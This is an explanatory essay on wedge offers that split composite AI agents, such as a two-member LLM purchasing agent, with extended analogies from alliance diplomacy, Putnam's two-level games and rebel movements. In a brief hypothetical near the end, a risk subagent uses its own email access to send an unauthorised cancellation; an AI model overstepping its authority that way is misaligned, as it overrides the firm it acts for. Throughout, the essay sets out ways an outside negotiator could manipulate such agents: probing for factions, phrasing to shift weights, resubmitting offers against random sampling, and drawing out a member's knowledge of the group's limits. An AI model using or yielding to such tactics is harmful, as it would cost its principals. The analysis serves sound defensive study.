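# Wedge strategies against AI agents made of several subagents

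## Composite agents and offers that divide them

A composite agent makes choices by combining the preferences or votes of several parts, called subagents or members, each with its own preferences. A wedge offer is an offer or threat designed to affect the members differently, so that they stop acting together. The tactic is much older than software. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) treats the maxim as a label for several related mechanisms, which it traces through labour law, imperialism, litigation and antitrust. Little has been written about using the tactic against AI agents, so most claims about that case are inferences from related fields.

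Walmart has used agents built on large language models (LLMs) to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Suppose a firm builds such an agent out of two members, one that minimises the price and one that minimises the expected loss from late or faulty deliveries. The firm has an incumbent supplier, and two rivals want the contract.

| Option | Price per unit | Expected loss per unit | Total |
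|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent supplier | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| Cut-price seller | $90 | $30 | $120 |
| Sound seller | $98 | $8 | $106 |
| Incumbent with a promised discount | $97 | $10 | $107 |

The cut-price seller words its offer to please only the price member. It emphasises the $10 saving in the message and removes the penalties for late delivery in an annex. The price member favours the offer and the risk member opposes it, so each is now a faction, meaning one or more subagents that rank a given proposal the same way, against the others. If the agent accepts, the firm saves $10 on price and loses $20 on deliveries. This outcome is called capture, which occurs when an outsider gets the composite agent to accept a proposal that harms its members taken together.

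The sound seller's offer is better for both members until the incumbent promises $3 off. The discount divides them, because the price member would now rather stay at $97 than switch at $98, although staying costs the firm a dollar more in total. If the agent turns the sound seller away, the incumbent has achieved blocking, in which an outsider gets a composite agent to reject a proposal that benefits its members taken together. The incumbent may not have to pay for the discount if it drops it once the rival has gone, which would put the firm back at $110.

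Both members here measure their losses in dollars, so the losses are easy to add. If one member tracked price and the other tracked carbon emissions, there would be no obvious total, and whether an offer amounts to capture would depend on how one weighs the two.

### How the decision rule sets the opponent's task

Under a unanimity rule, a change happens only if every subagent agrees, so each holds a veto. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on the theory of agents, describes a committee of this kind, in which each member approves a change only if it doesn't lower that member's own utility. Seen from outside, such a committee has incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options, even as equally good, and keeps whichever it already has. The cut-price offer fails under this rule because the risk member would lose $20. The incumbent's discount still works, because an opponent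 who wants to block a switch has to win over only one member.

Voting rules with a lower threshold change those numbers. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a comparison of rules for teams of language models, uses three levels of agreement: more than 50%, more than 66%, and everyone. If acceptance takes q votes out of n, refusal takes n − q + 1 votes against. In a team of five, an opponent therefore needs three votes for capture and three for blocking under majority rule, four and two under the 66% rule, and five and one under unanimity. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one vote makes capture one vote harder and blocking one vote easier. If some members already lean the opponent's way, it may need to win over fewer. A similar trade-off appears in ordinary question answering, where *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) reports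 that consensus rules did better on unanswerable questions and voting did better on a full set with more answerable ones.

Under a weighted-sum rule, the agent multiplies each member's gain or loss by a weight, adds the results, and accepts if the sum is positive, without taking a vote. With equal weights, the cut-price offer scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent refuses it. The incumbent's discount also fails, because the price member prefers it to the sound seller by $1, while the risk member prefers the sound seller by $2. In this example, the equal-weight sum resists both manipulations, whereas giving each member a veto or letting the price member decide alone would fail against at least one of them.

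An agent that adds up its members' weighted scores can accept a bad offer if the weights are wrong or the members misjudge their own stakes, and an opponent can look for either weakness. Once the price member's weight passes two thirds, the cut-price offer scores above zero, and a seller who knows this can write contracts that put all the benefit into the price. If the annex is obscure enough that the risk member puts the expected loss at $15 instead of $30, it reports a net loss of $5 against the price member's gain of $10, and the equal-weight sum is positive. Under unanimity, the risk member would still refuse despite its error, because any loss is enough for a veto.

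### Where the members come from

The simplest composite agent is a team of separate models. *PartnerMAS* (2025) describes a system for choosing business partners in which three specialised agents act as a venture capital committee. Each assesses the candidates independently, criticises the others' reasoning without seeing their scores, and then revises its own judgement. Commercial negotiating systems can also be composite, though less obviously. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists rule-based approval layers, databases for checking costs, escalation protocols and human sign-off as the components that surround the language model in production. An approval layer that can stop a deal is in effect a member with a veto.

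A single model becomes composite when it serves several principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give each user a utility function and have the agent maximise the weighted sum of these utilities, with weights set from outside. Hard constraints limit what the agent may do. For instance, it may not satisfy a junior user at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one, or reveal private information to someone without access. In one test, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks for it to continue, and the agent must decide which instruction to follow. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that even leading systems often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' objectives conflicted.

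They also warn that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording, or roles that appear often. The interfaces they tested put every user's words into a single "user" role, with only a text label to tell the speakers apart. Their tests measure whether models obey stated policies and don't include an outsider bargaining with the group. Still, if phrasing can change whose request prevails, it is a modest inference from their results that an opponent may be able to shift the effective weights by phrasing alone, without improving the terms for anybody.

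The remaining possibility is to model a single network as a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning of models trained to reason at length with that of conventional models on 8,262 problems. Shifts of perspective were about 21 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's, after controlling for length. For another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, open conflicts between perspectives were about 29 points more common than in its conventional counterpart. In a separate experiment, conversational habits such as self-questioning became more common in a base model during training that rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting. Another language model labelled the text, and a human rater substantially agreed with its labels. This is decent evidence that the written reasoning contains conflicting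 perspectives, but it falls well short of showing subagents with lasting preferences that an outsider could bargain with.

### Pooling subagents inside one network

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) models a neural network mathematically as a group of subagents. It represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the view that an agent predicts the outcomes it tries to bring about. A subagent with distribution Pᵢ gets utility log Pᵢ(o) from outcome o, so its utility is higher for outcomes it rated more likely. The paper uses the logarithm because language models are normally trained to maximise log-probability.

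The subagents combine by weighted logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, the group raises every member's probability to the power of that member's weight βᵢ, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and Z rescales the result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so this is the weighted-sum rule in a form that yields probabilities. Any member with positive weight can in effect veto an outcome by giving it probability zero, which makes the group's probability zero as well.

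Lee and colleagues then ask when joining the pool makes a member better off. They take the member's average utility when outcomes follow the pooled distribution and subtract its average utility when outcomes follow its own. With only two outcomes, two members with different distributions can never both come out ahead. Let the outcomes be "accept" and "refuse", let member i put probability xᵢ on accepting, and let the pool put probability x on it. The member's change in utility is

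(x − xᵢ) × ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The first factor is how far pooling moves the probability of acceptance from the member's own figure. The second is positive if the member leans towards accepting and negative if it leans towards refusing. The pooled probability is always strictly between the two members' figures, so with any positive weights, one member can gain only if the other loses. Suppose the price member puts 0.8 on accepting and the risk member 0.2. With equal weights the pooled probability is 0.5, and each member loses 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. If both lean towards accepting, at 0.6 and 0.9, the pooled probability is near 0.79. The member at 0.6 gains about 0.08, and the member at 0.9 loses about 0.25 because the outcome it favours has become less likely.

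A joint gain becomes possible with three or more outcomes. Lee and colleagues prove this by building an example around an outcome that every member already favours. As an illustration, suppose both members put a probability of 0.899 on a standard contract. The price member puts 0.1 on a stripped-down contract and 0.001 on a fully insured one, and the risk member reverses those two figures. Multiplying the probabilities shrinks the shares of the stripped-down and fully insured contracts, because each member has nearly ruled out the one the other prefers. The equal-weight pool puts about 0.978 on the standard contract, and each member's average utility rises by about 0.13.

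Some sets of members are so incompatible that no positive weights make all of them better off, however many outcomes there are. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities directly, never produces a joint gain under this measure, because it amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide. A member's score is also highest when all the probability is on its favourite outcome, so part of the apparent gain in the three-outcome example comes from the group's probabilities being more concentrated than either member's.

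The model behind the two-outcome result has no outside bargainer, so applying the result to an opponent who allows only yes or no is inference. The theorem compares pooling with a member deciding alone, not with the situation before the offer arrived, and a yes-or-no offer can easily leave both members better off than no deal, as the sound seller's does. The result does seem relevant in a narrower way, because an opponent who insists on yes or no removes the third option on which the members might have agreed. An agent that can make a counter-offer may get that option back, for example by asking the cut-price seller to restore the late-delivery penalties for a slightly higher price. Repeated offers are another concern if the agent draws its answer at random from the pool. If the probability of a yes is 0.5 per attempt, a seller who may submit the same offer three times gets at least one yes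 87.5% of the time.

### What an opponent needs

An opponent has to know an agent's factions, or guess them well, to aim a wedge offer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that the person negotiating with an agent can probe, pressure, flatter or invent urgency to extract information. A composite agent's replies alone may be enough to reveal its factions. A seller can change the price in one message and the delivery terms in the next, and note which change draws an objection. The seller doesn't need this test if the agent explains its refusals in writing.

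The opponent must also be able to affect the members separately. Posner and colleagues list sabotaged communication, bribes and penalties among an outsider's means of preventing cooperation. Bribing people usually requires some private contact. Bribing software members may not, because a contract term that raises one member's score has the same effect in a message that all of them read. Private offers can even work less well than public ones. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) studies offers to several parties whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. It finds that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed under some conditions when everyone can observe them, but not when the offers are private and each party that receives a surprising one still assumes the others received the expected terms. If that carries over to composite agents, a shared log of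 all offers is no protection by itself, and might help the opponent by making the offers visible to every member. Separate terms can still hurt a group when they are offered. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) shows a defendant making simultaneous take-it-or-leave-it offers to several plaintiffs, who settle for less than their claims are jointly worth.

Finally, the members must have reason to act on what the opponent promises or threatens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways bargaining agents abuse trust. In cheap talk, an agent misrepresents its position to get an agreement. In last-mile betrayal, it builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. The incumbent's $3 discount could be either. If the price member takes the promise at face value, the incumbent can block the sound seller without paying anything.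 If the member counts only discounts written into the contract, the incumbent has to pay $3 on every unit to keep the business, and the firm loses at most $1 by staying, the difference between $107 and $106.

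## Splitting alliances and divided movements in international politics

The governments in an alliance, like the price member and the risk member of the purchasing agent, want different things and lose strength when they stop acting together. Outsiders have long tried to separate allies, which scholars of international relations call a wedge strategy. Much of the theory comes from Timothy Crawford, a political scientist at Boston College.

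### Selective accommodation

*Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford, 2011) argues that the wedge strategies likely to matter most work through selective accommodation. The divider makes concessions to one member, or likely member, of an opposing alliance to detach or neutralise it. A defender can use this method to reduce the number of enemies it faces at once. An expanding power can use it to stop a coalition from forming against it, by giving potential opponents a reason to leave the fighting to others, join the stronger side or avoid attention.

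In *The Power to Divide*, Crawford (2022) applies the argument to eight episodes of alliance diplomacy around the two world wars. He finds that dividers do best when their concessions are credible, and that their own alliances can hinder them. At a 2022 discussion hosted by CNA, an American defence research organisation, he used the theory to draw up questions for a government considering such a strategy. One concerns the target's strategic weight, which is how much harder the main enemy would be to deal with if the target moved closer to it. Another is whether the divider can outbid that enemy on the issues the target cares about most, and deliver the reward by itself and reasonably soon. The divider also has to decide how far the target needs to move, since neutrality is generally easier to obtain than a change of sides. Finally, the divider's own allies have to agree on who the main enemy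 is and how to treat the target.

Most of this fits into an inequality, if one accepts some simplification. The target takes the offer if

p × R > S + C

Here R is the value the target puts on the reward, and p is the chance that the divider delivers it. S is the value of what the target gets by staying with or joining the other side, and C is what the target loses by changing course, including through any broken promises. Strategic weight doesn't appear because it affects how much the divider should be willing to offer. The divider's alliances limit R, since an ally may refuse to give up something the target wants.

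### Germany's offers to Japan and the Soviet Union

Japan declared war on Germany on 23 August 1914 in the spirit of its alliance with Britain. Ishizu writes in *Japan and the First World War* that Japan aimed to take the German base at Tsingtao on the Chinese mainland and Germany's island groups in the western Pacific. A largely Japanese force took Tsingtao on 7 November, after the islands north of the equator had fallen. The fighting in Europe was far away. Leaders in Tokyo saw the war as an opportunity to enlarge their empire and settle their disputes with China on favorable terms, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

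Japan therefore looked like a promising target. It had already won most of what it wanted from Germany and had little reason to care who held Belgium. In January 1916 its premier, Okuma, said that Germany had proposed a separate peace to Japan and Russia and that both had immediately refused, according to the Auckland Star's *Germany in the Grip of Finance* (1916). Japan had joined its allies' pledge against separate peace the previous October, and Bryan's *Japan and the War*, written from Tokyo in January, noted how soon the news followed a public declaration by Japan. Okuma was reassuring those allies, so he had a motive to overstate how quick the refusal was. Other approaches went through third parties. *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917*, a memoir by a Russian diplomat, recalls Turkish representatives sounding out their Japanese colleagues, whom they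 could meet because their countries weren't at war.

The inequality suggests why the bid failed. Germany could most obviously offer territories that Japan already occupied, so R was little more than a legal title. Even that title depended on Germany having a say in the final peace, which lowered p. Staying with Britain kept the conquests safe and gave Japan a claim to support at the peace conference. Leaving would have meant breaking a public pledge and risking a quarrel with the world's strongest navy.

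In June 1917 the press was still reporting German interest in a bargain over the same territories. *Intriguing for Peace*, a wire report relaying a British newspaper, says Germany was apparently ready to cancel the Tsingtao lease in return for money. The source was hostile and the details may be wrong, but Germany had already lost Tsingtao and was not in a strong position to bargain. Japan may have gained more from the approaches than Germany did, because a target that tells its allies about a rival offer can use it to ask for better terms.

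Germany had much more to offer the Soviet Union in 1939. Crawford's chapter *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939* attributes German policy to two of Hitler's beliefs. He thought that if Britain and France intervened in a war over Poland, he would need Soviet neutrality to win, because it would weaken their blockade. He also thought that losing Moscow as a potential ally would probably shock Britain and France into abandoning Poland.

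Britain and France were negotiating with Moscow that summer, but they couldn't match the strategic benefits Germany offered. An alliance with them would have committed the Soviet Union to a war, while Germany offered to keep it out of one. A secret protocol to the pact of 23 August also divided much of Eastern Europe between Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had to change little, since it was uncommitted and Germany only wanted a formal agreement that it would stay that way. Germany's own alliances were barely an obstacle. Italy, its only formal military ally, was weaker, had little at stake in the bargain and favoured a compromise with Moscow.

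Hitler got Soviet neutrality, but it did not deter Britain and France as he had expected, and they declared war on 3 September 1939. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. A real concession from a divider can become worthless within two years, so a target that looks only at the size of the reward will overvalue it.

### When the divider is itself an alliance

Early in the First World War, the Entente powers of Britain, France and Russia tried two wedge strategies, one of which aimed to keep the Ottoman Empire neutral in 1914. They agreed on this modest goal and on using concessions to reach it, but not on how much Ottoman neutrality was worth. According to *The Entente Fails to Keep Turkey Neutral, 1914*, the three were roughly equal in power and dependence, and their disagreement reduced the reward they could offer the Ottoman Empire, which joined the other side.

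Italy looked harder to win over in 1915 because it would have to break an existing alliance and enter a war, both of which made C high. The Entente powers at first disagreed over Italy too, but came to agree that it could tip the balance. They then made side bargains with one another and put together an offer well above what Italy's former allies offered. *The Entente Realigns Italy, 1915* adds that the size of the offer helped the Italian government defend intervention against strong opposition at home.

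Within about a year, the same three powers failed at the easier task and succeeded at the harder one. The comparison supports Crawford's claim about agreement among the dividers, but two cases can't isolate the effect of agreement from other factors, such as the secret alliance the Ottoman government had already signed with Germany in August 1914. In terms of composite agents, the side bargains were internal transfers, meaning compensation that one member gives another in return for its agreement. These transfers helped a coalition make a wedge offer, and transfers could presumably also help a coalition resist one.

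Selective accommodation can work even when the other side offers territory. Crawford (2008) points out in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* that German help might have won Spain Gibraltar and parts of Morocco. Spain still stayed out of the Second World War in 1940. It was short of food and recovering from its civil war, and Britain and the United States could supply what it needed most urgently. They offered this help on the condition that Spain stayed out.

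### When dividers turn to coercion

Crawford considers rewards more effective than coercion, which can push the members of an opposing alliance closer together. In *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013), Yasuhiro Izumikawa replies that enough historical counterexamples exist to require an explanation. He agrees that dividers usually prefer rewards, but argues that they turn to coercion when the target's strong alignment with the main enemy poses a grave threat and they lack the reward power to break it.

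His cases come from American policy towards the alliance between China and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. In January 1950 President Truman said that the United States would give no military aid to the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, and some American officials hoped that this restraint would keep China's new communist government from depending on Moscow. China signed an alliance with the Soviet Union the next month and was fighting American troops in Korea by the end of the year. The threat was now severe, and Washington wouldn't offer the rewards Beijing would have valued, such as Taiwan and diplomatic recognition. By December 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was arguing that maximum pressure on China would strain the alliance more than easing the pressure would.

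This kind of pressure tries to reduce S without changing R, by making the target need more from its partner than the partner is willing to provide. If the partner meets the need in full, the alliance may become stronger, but the partner has fewer resources for other purposes.

Taffer, a CNA analyst, said at the 2022 discussion that the United States split China and the Soviet Union by applying coercion first and accommodation later. The alliance collapsed, and the United States came to terms with China in the 1970s. It is hard to judge how much the pressure contributed, because the two communist governments also quarrelled over ideology, nuclear weapons and leadership of their movement.

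Izumikawa explains why a divider chooses coercion, but not how often coercion works. His argument also makes success rates harder to interpret. If dividers reserve threats for targets they lack the means to win over with rewards, threats will fail more often than rewards even if they are no worse as a tool.

The problem affects CNA's *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022), which examines six recent attempts by Russia or China to divide the United States from its allies. Only Russia's use of arms sales to separate Turkey from the rest of NATO was a clear success. The analysts conclude that rewards generally work better and that coercion sometimes backfires, as when Australia moved closer to Washington. They also found that Russia and China tended to start with rewards and turn to harsher methods when these failed. *Why China Coerces Asia-Pacific Secondary States*,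 a dissertation on the dispute over an American missile-defence system in South Korea, describes the same order, with coercion as a last resort. Many of the coercive attempts therefore targeted states that had already refused rewards.

*China's Wedge Strategies* (Yin, 2023) examines China's attempt to separate Vietnam from the Soviet Union between 1975 and 1979, which also ended in force. China cut off aid to Vietnam in 1978, Vietnam signed a treaty with Moscow that November, and China invaded the following February. Vietnam had been moving towards Moscow before the aid stopped, so the cutoff may not have pushed it into the treaty.

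Researchers have more recently studied how governments choose among these methods. In *Designing Wedge Strategies*, Yin and Papa (2025) treat wedging as a form of negotiation and apply their framework to American choices in the Indo-Pacific and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They call for a wider range of options and for operational as well as strategic planning. They also think scholars need to reconsider what makes wedge strategies effective, particularly against alignments like BRICS, a grouping of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. Members of a loose grouping have few formal commitments to break, so it is less clear what would count as a successful split.

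The American debate about Russia and China shows how much an ally can offer to keep a partner. Commentators use the term "reverse Nixon" for courting Russia to weaken its ties with China. According to CNA's *Russia and China Have Drawn Closer* (2025), China sells Russia computer chips and machine tools that its war industry needs, and the two have avoided antagonism in Central Asia. To divide them, the United States would have to match those supplies or offer something Russia wants more. At the 2022 discussion, Taffer doubted that American voters or allies would accept the most obvious offer, which is help with a settlement in Ukraine that suits Moscow.

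A voting rule can make an alliance much easier to divide. NATO decides by unanimity, so Crawford warned that an adversary can gain a large advantage by winning over a single ally, even a very weak one. A weak ally's veto counts as much as the strongest ally's, even though its absence from a battle might hardly matter, and it may be easier to win over.

### Bargaining with a divided government

Governments are composite too. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, Robert Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other. At Level II, each side's domestic constituents decide whether to ratify the result, by a formal vote or by going along with it. A negotiator's win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would gain enough Level II support in a straight yes-or-no decision.

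A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a large win-set also weakens a negotiator, because the other side can push for terms that the negotiator's constituents would barely accept. A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that further concessions would fail at home. Putnam attributes the size of a win-set to the constituents' preferences and coalitions, the institutions for ratification, and the negotiators' strategies. For example, the American requirement of a two-thirds Senate vote for treaties gives a smaller win-set than a simple majority would.

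The idea applies to the purchasing agent with little change. The incumbent charges $100 with an expected loss of $10. If each member has a veto, the win-set contains every contract with a price of at most $100 and an expected loss of at most $10. If the agent instead adds price and expected loss with equal weights, the win-set contains every contract with a total of at most $110. The second set includes the first, plus contracts such as $104 with an expected loss of $3, which the price member would veto even though it would save the firm $3 in total. Vetoes give a seller less room to move the terms in its own favor, but they also rule out some deals that would be good for both sides.

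Putnam's treatment of side payments comes closest to a theory of wedge offers. A negotiator can compensate people whose support for a deal is in doubt, using domestic resources or those of the foreign government. Putnam argues that this compensation should be judged by how much it raises the chance of ratification, regardless of its value to the country as a whole. A trade concession that wins over an undecided legislator helps ratification more than a larger one that benefits an existing supporter. By the same reasoning, a government should aim trade retaliation at the uncommitted, since committed supporters and opponents won't change their votes.

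Suppose a treaty needs 67 votes out of 100 and has 64. A concession worth $500 million spread evenly over the country might change no votes, while one worth $30 million to the constituents of three undecided senators could be enough to pass it. The targeted concession is capture if the treaty leaves the country $200 million worse off, but if the treaty leaves it $200 million better off, the same concession keeps a minority from blocking a good deal. An agent that refuses all targeted concessions would therefore lose some beneficial agreements along with the harmful ones.

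Foreign pressure can also help a domestic faction get a policy it already wanted. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to end controls on domestic oil prices. In each government, an influential minority already favoured the policy the other country wanted. International pressure gave these minorities a deal they could cite in support of the policy, and Putnam doubts that either government would have adopted its policy without that pressure. In effect, each country found allies inside the other's government without having to bribe them.

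An offer can be useful to a divider even when the other side's leaders refuse it, because it can still influence their constituents. In December 1916 Germany publicly proposed peace talks, expecting the Allies to decline. Its chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought a refusal would rally German left-wingers to the war effort and encourage anti-war feeling in France and Russia, according to 1914-1918-online. That feeling might later help Germany persuade one of the two countries to sign a separate peace.

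### Concessions to moderates and extremists

Rebel and separatist movements often contain a faction that would settle for limited concessions and another that wouldn't. In *Conciliation, Counterterrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (2005), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita builds a formal model of what happens when a government makes an offer that only the moderates accept. In the model, the moderates leave the fight, extremists take control of the organisation, and it becomes more militant.

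Violence can rise while a movement shrinks. Suppose a movement has ten units of resources, and its moderate leaders spend 20% of them, or two units, on violence. The moderates then accept an offer and leave with six units. The extremists control the remaining four and spend 75% of them, or three units, on violence. If the moderates had taken eight units with them, the extremists would have spent only 1.5, so the effect depends on how much of the movement the offer removes.

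Bueno de Mesquita also explains why a government would make such an offer and why the moderates would believe it, when the government might seem free to break its promise once they have given up their weapons. Former militants know things the government needs, such as how the organisation works and who belongs to it. The government keeps its promise because it wants their continuing help against the extremists, and the moderates help partly because doing so makes the promise credible. A government may rationally accept more violence for a time if this gives it a better chance of defeating the militants who remain. Bueno de Mesquita applies the model to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The aftermath of the Anglo-Irish Treaty of 1921 also resembles the model, as the Irish leaders who accepted the treaty used British weapons in a civil war against those who rejected it.

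In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter (2002) argue that extremist violence can stop a settlement from taking hold by destroying the government's trust in the moderates. After an attack, the government can't be sure whether the moderates were unable to prevent it or chose not to. Attacks do the most damage when the government thinks the moderates are strong, because it is then harder to blame their failure on weakness.

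Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. Suppose a government puts the probability that the moderates are trustworthy at 0.7. If they are strong, it expects an attack with probability 0.1 under trustworthy moderates and 0.6 under untrustworthy ones. After an attack, its estimate falls to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28

If the moderates are weak, attacks are likely either way, say with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the estimate falls only to about 0.66. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the same attack can end one peace process and barely affect another.

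Kydd and Walter cite figures on 14 peace agreements signed in civil wars between 1988 and 1998. When terrorist violence occurred, the parties put 25% of the agreements into effect, compared with 60% when it didn't. With only 14 cases, these percentages imply one of four agreements with violence and six of ten without, so a single different outcome could change them considerably. Extremists may also attack more often when an agreement is already in trouble. The figures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that the violence caused the failures.

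Both of these models concern what happens to a movement after a government makes an offer. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham's *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011) asks which movements get offers. If governments make concessions mainly to settle disputes, they should prefer united movements, whose leaders can commit the whole movement. If they make concessions as part of a longer bargaining process, to learn what the factions want and strengthen the moderates, they should concede more often to divided ones.

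Cunningham compiled data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and the concessions governments made to them. In her statistical estimates, divided movements were more likely to receive concessions, but concessions to united movements were more likely to end the dispute. She concludes that governments use concessions mostly as a bargaining tool and intend relatively few as a final settlement.

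Her result suggests that division doesn't always leave a group worse off. A divided movement may get more concessions from the state than a united one, although counting concessions doesn't show how much each was worth. Governments may also concede for reasons unrelated to factions, and those reasons could be more common where movements are divided. Tentatively, a composite agent whose subagents visibly disagree may attract offers, some of them useful, but a large number of offers isn't a sign that the agent is doing well.

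### Allies can leave, subagents usually cannot

No study described here involved a composite AI agent, so what follows is inference. An ally can leave, which is the largest difference between an alliance and such an agent. In 1939 the Soviet Union took its reward and left others to fight. A subagent usually shares one body, one memory and one set of actions with the other subagents, so it can't make a separate deal. If the purchasing agent accepts the cut-price seller's offer, the same firm gets both the $10 saving and the late deliveries.

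A subagent with a separate score can behave much like an ally that leaves its alliance. The price member doesn't count late deliveries as a loss, so it supports the offer as readily as if someone else had to bear them. This may make a subagent easier to win over than an ally. Governments have many interests and can usually foresee some harm to themselves from a partner's defeat, whereas a subagent with a narrow objective may see none.

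Crawford's question about outbidding also applies here, where the rival bidders are the other members. When the incumbent supplier promises a $3 discount to block the sound seller, switching costs the price member $1 and gains the risk member $2. If the risk member transferred between $1 and $2 to the price member, both would be better off switching. The Entente's side bargains similarly made a joint offer to Italy possible. But the members need something to transfer, such as budget, influence over later decisions or points that both value, and many designs don't provide this.

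A member that stops objecting is the equivalent of a neutral party. An opponent may be able to make a member indifferent to a bad offer even if they can't make the offer attractive. Whether this is enough depends on how the agent counts abstentions. Suppose three of five members oppose an offer and two support it, and the opponent persuades two of the three to abstain. The offer passes by two votes to one if the rule requires a majority of votes cast, but fails if it requires three votes in favour.

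Coercion may backfire less often against subagents than against states. Australia could respond to Chinese pressure by seeking closer ties with the United States. A subagent with a fixed objective and no means of helping the others has no comparable response, and will compare the threatened loss with the loss from giving in. Subagents built on language models might react to the tone of a threat as well as its content, so experiments are needed to test this. In formal models of sequential attack, the other subagents can also draw conclusions from what happens to the one under threat.

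A shared memory makes a secret side deal like the one in 1939 harder to hide from the other members. But it also gives every subagent the same information, and Bueno de Mesquita's moderates were valuable to the government for what they knew. If an opponent can get one member to talk, for example by asking it which terms would satisfy the others, it could learn the limits of the whole group. The opponent might get this information without conceding much, by offering better terms to a member that talks, which economists would study as a discriminatory contract.

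The extremists Kydd and Walter describe could plant a bomb without anyone's approval. Most subagents can't act alone like this, because their preferences affect the world only through the collective decision. But in a team of models, one member may have its own access to email or payments. If the risk member sent the supplier an unauthorised cancellation, it could wreck an agreement the others had accepted, and the supplier couldn't tell whether the others had failed to stop it or had chosen not to.

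When Russia left the First World War in 1918, Britain and France could plan without it. Subagents share a body, so one that an outsider has won over stays in the agent, keeps its vote and helps judge that outsider's next offer. The others have to keep deciding alongside it unless the designers can suspend it or change the weight of its vote.

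## A committee in which every member has a veto

One weak ally can block a decision in an alliance that requires unanimity, as NATO does. An AI agent can have the same weakness even if nobody built it as a committee. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) argues that any agent whose preferences are consistent but incomplete behaves like a group whose members must all agree before anything changes. Neither he nor the other writers in this debate focus on a manipulative outsider, so the opponents in the examples below are additions, and the conclusions about them are inferences.

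### How a committee stands in for missing preferences

Wentworth's example is a pizza buyer who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. If the pizza already has one of the two toppings, the buyer won't swap it for the other.

Suppose we draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the buyer would swap it for. The preferences are consistent if no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. If a path does lead back, the buyer could pay a little for each swap and end up with the original pizza and less money.

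We can then place the pizzas in a space so that an arrow runs from A to B exactly when B is higher on every dimension. Each dimension serves as one committee member's utility, and the smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. One dimension isn't enough for the pizza buyer, since it would either rank pepperoni against mushroom or make them equal. Two are enough, with cheese at (0, 0), pepperoni at (2, 1), mushroom at (1, 2) and both toppings at (3, 3). One member then favours pepperoni and the other favours mushroom, and the swaps they both approve are exactly the ones the buyer would make. A finite committee is enough for any finite set of options, though an infinite set may need an infinite committee.

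Economists have a similar idea. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) covers preferences with a multi-utility representation, in which one option ranks above another only if every utility function in a set agrees. It also notes that a group's preferences are often incomplete.

The order dimension can be smaller than the number of members a designer put in. If a firm gives vetoes to five members, but three of them never object to anything the other two accept, the agent behaves like a committee of two, and an opponent only has to study those two. But the agent's choices reveal only how each member ranks the options. Moving mushroom from (1, 2) to (1, 2.9) changes no decision, so an outsider who watches the swaps can't tell how strongly a member prefers one option to another.

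### Worthwhile offers that the committee refuses

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine themselves as a two-member committee that has to agree on a pizza. The table gives their utilities, with an added column for the total.

| Topping | John | David | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

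When someone offers to replace the pair's current pizza, they accept only if both prefer the new one. No single utility function describes the pair's choices. They won't swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction, so a utility function would have to score the two equally. The same goes for anchovy and pepperoni. That would make mushroom and pepperoni equal too, but both members prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences like these strongly incomplete, meaning that the group prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either.

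Suppose the pair has a mushroom pizza, and a pizzeria must offer to replace it but would rather not. They would accept pepperoni, so the pizzeria offers anchovy. Anchovy would raise the pair's total from 3 to 4 but lower John's from 2 to 1, so he vetoes it. The pizzeria has blocked a beneficial change by offering the version that one member dislikes.

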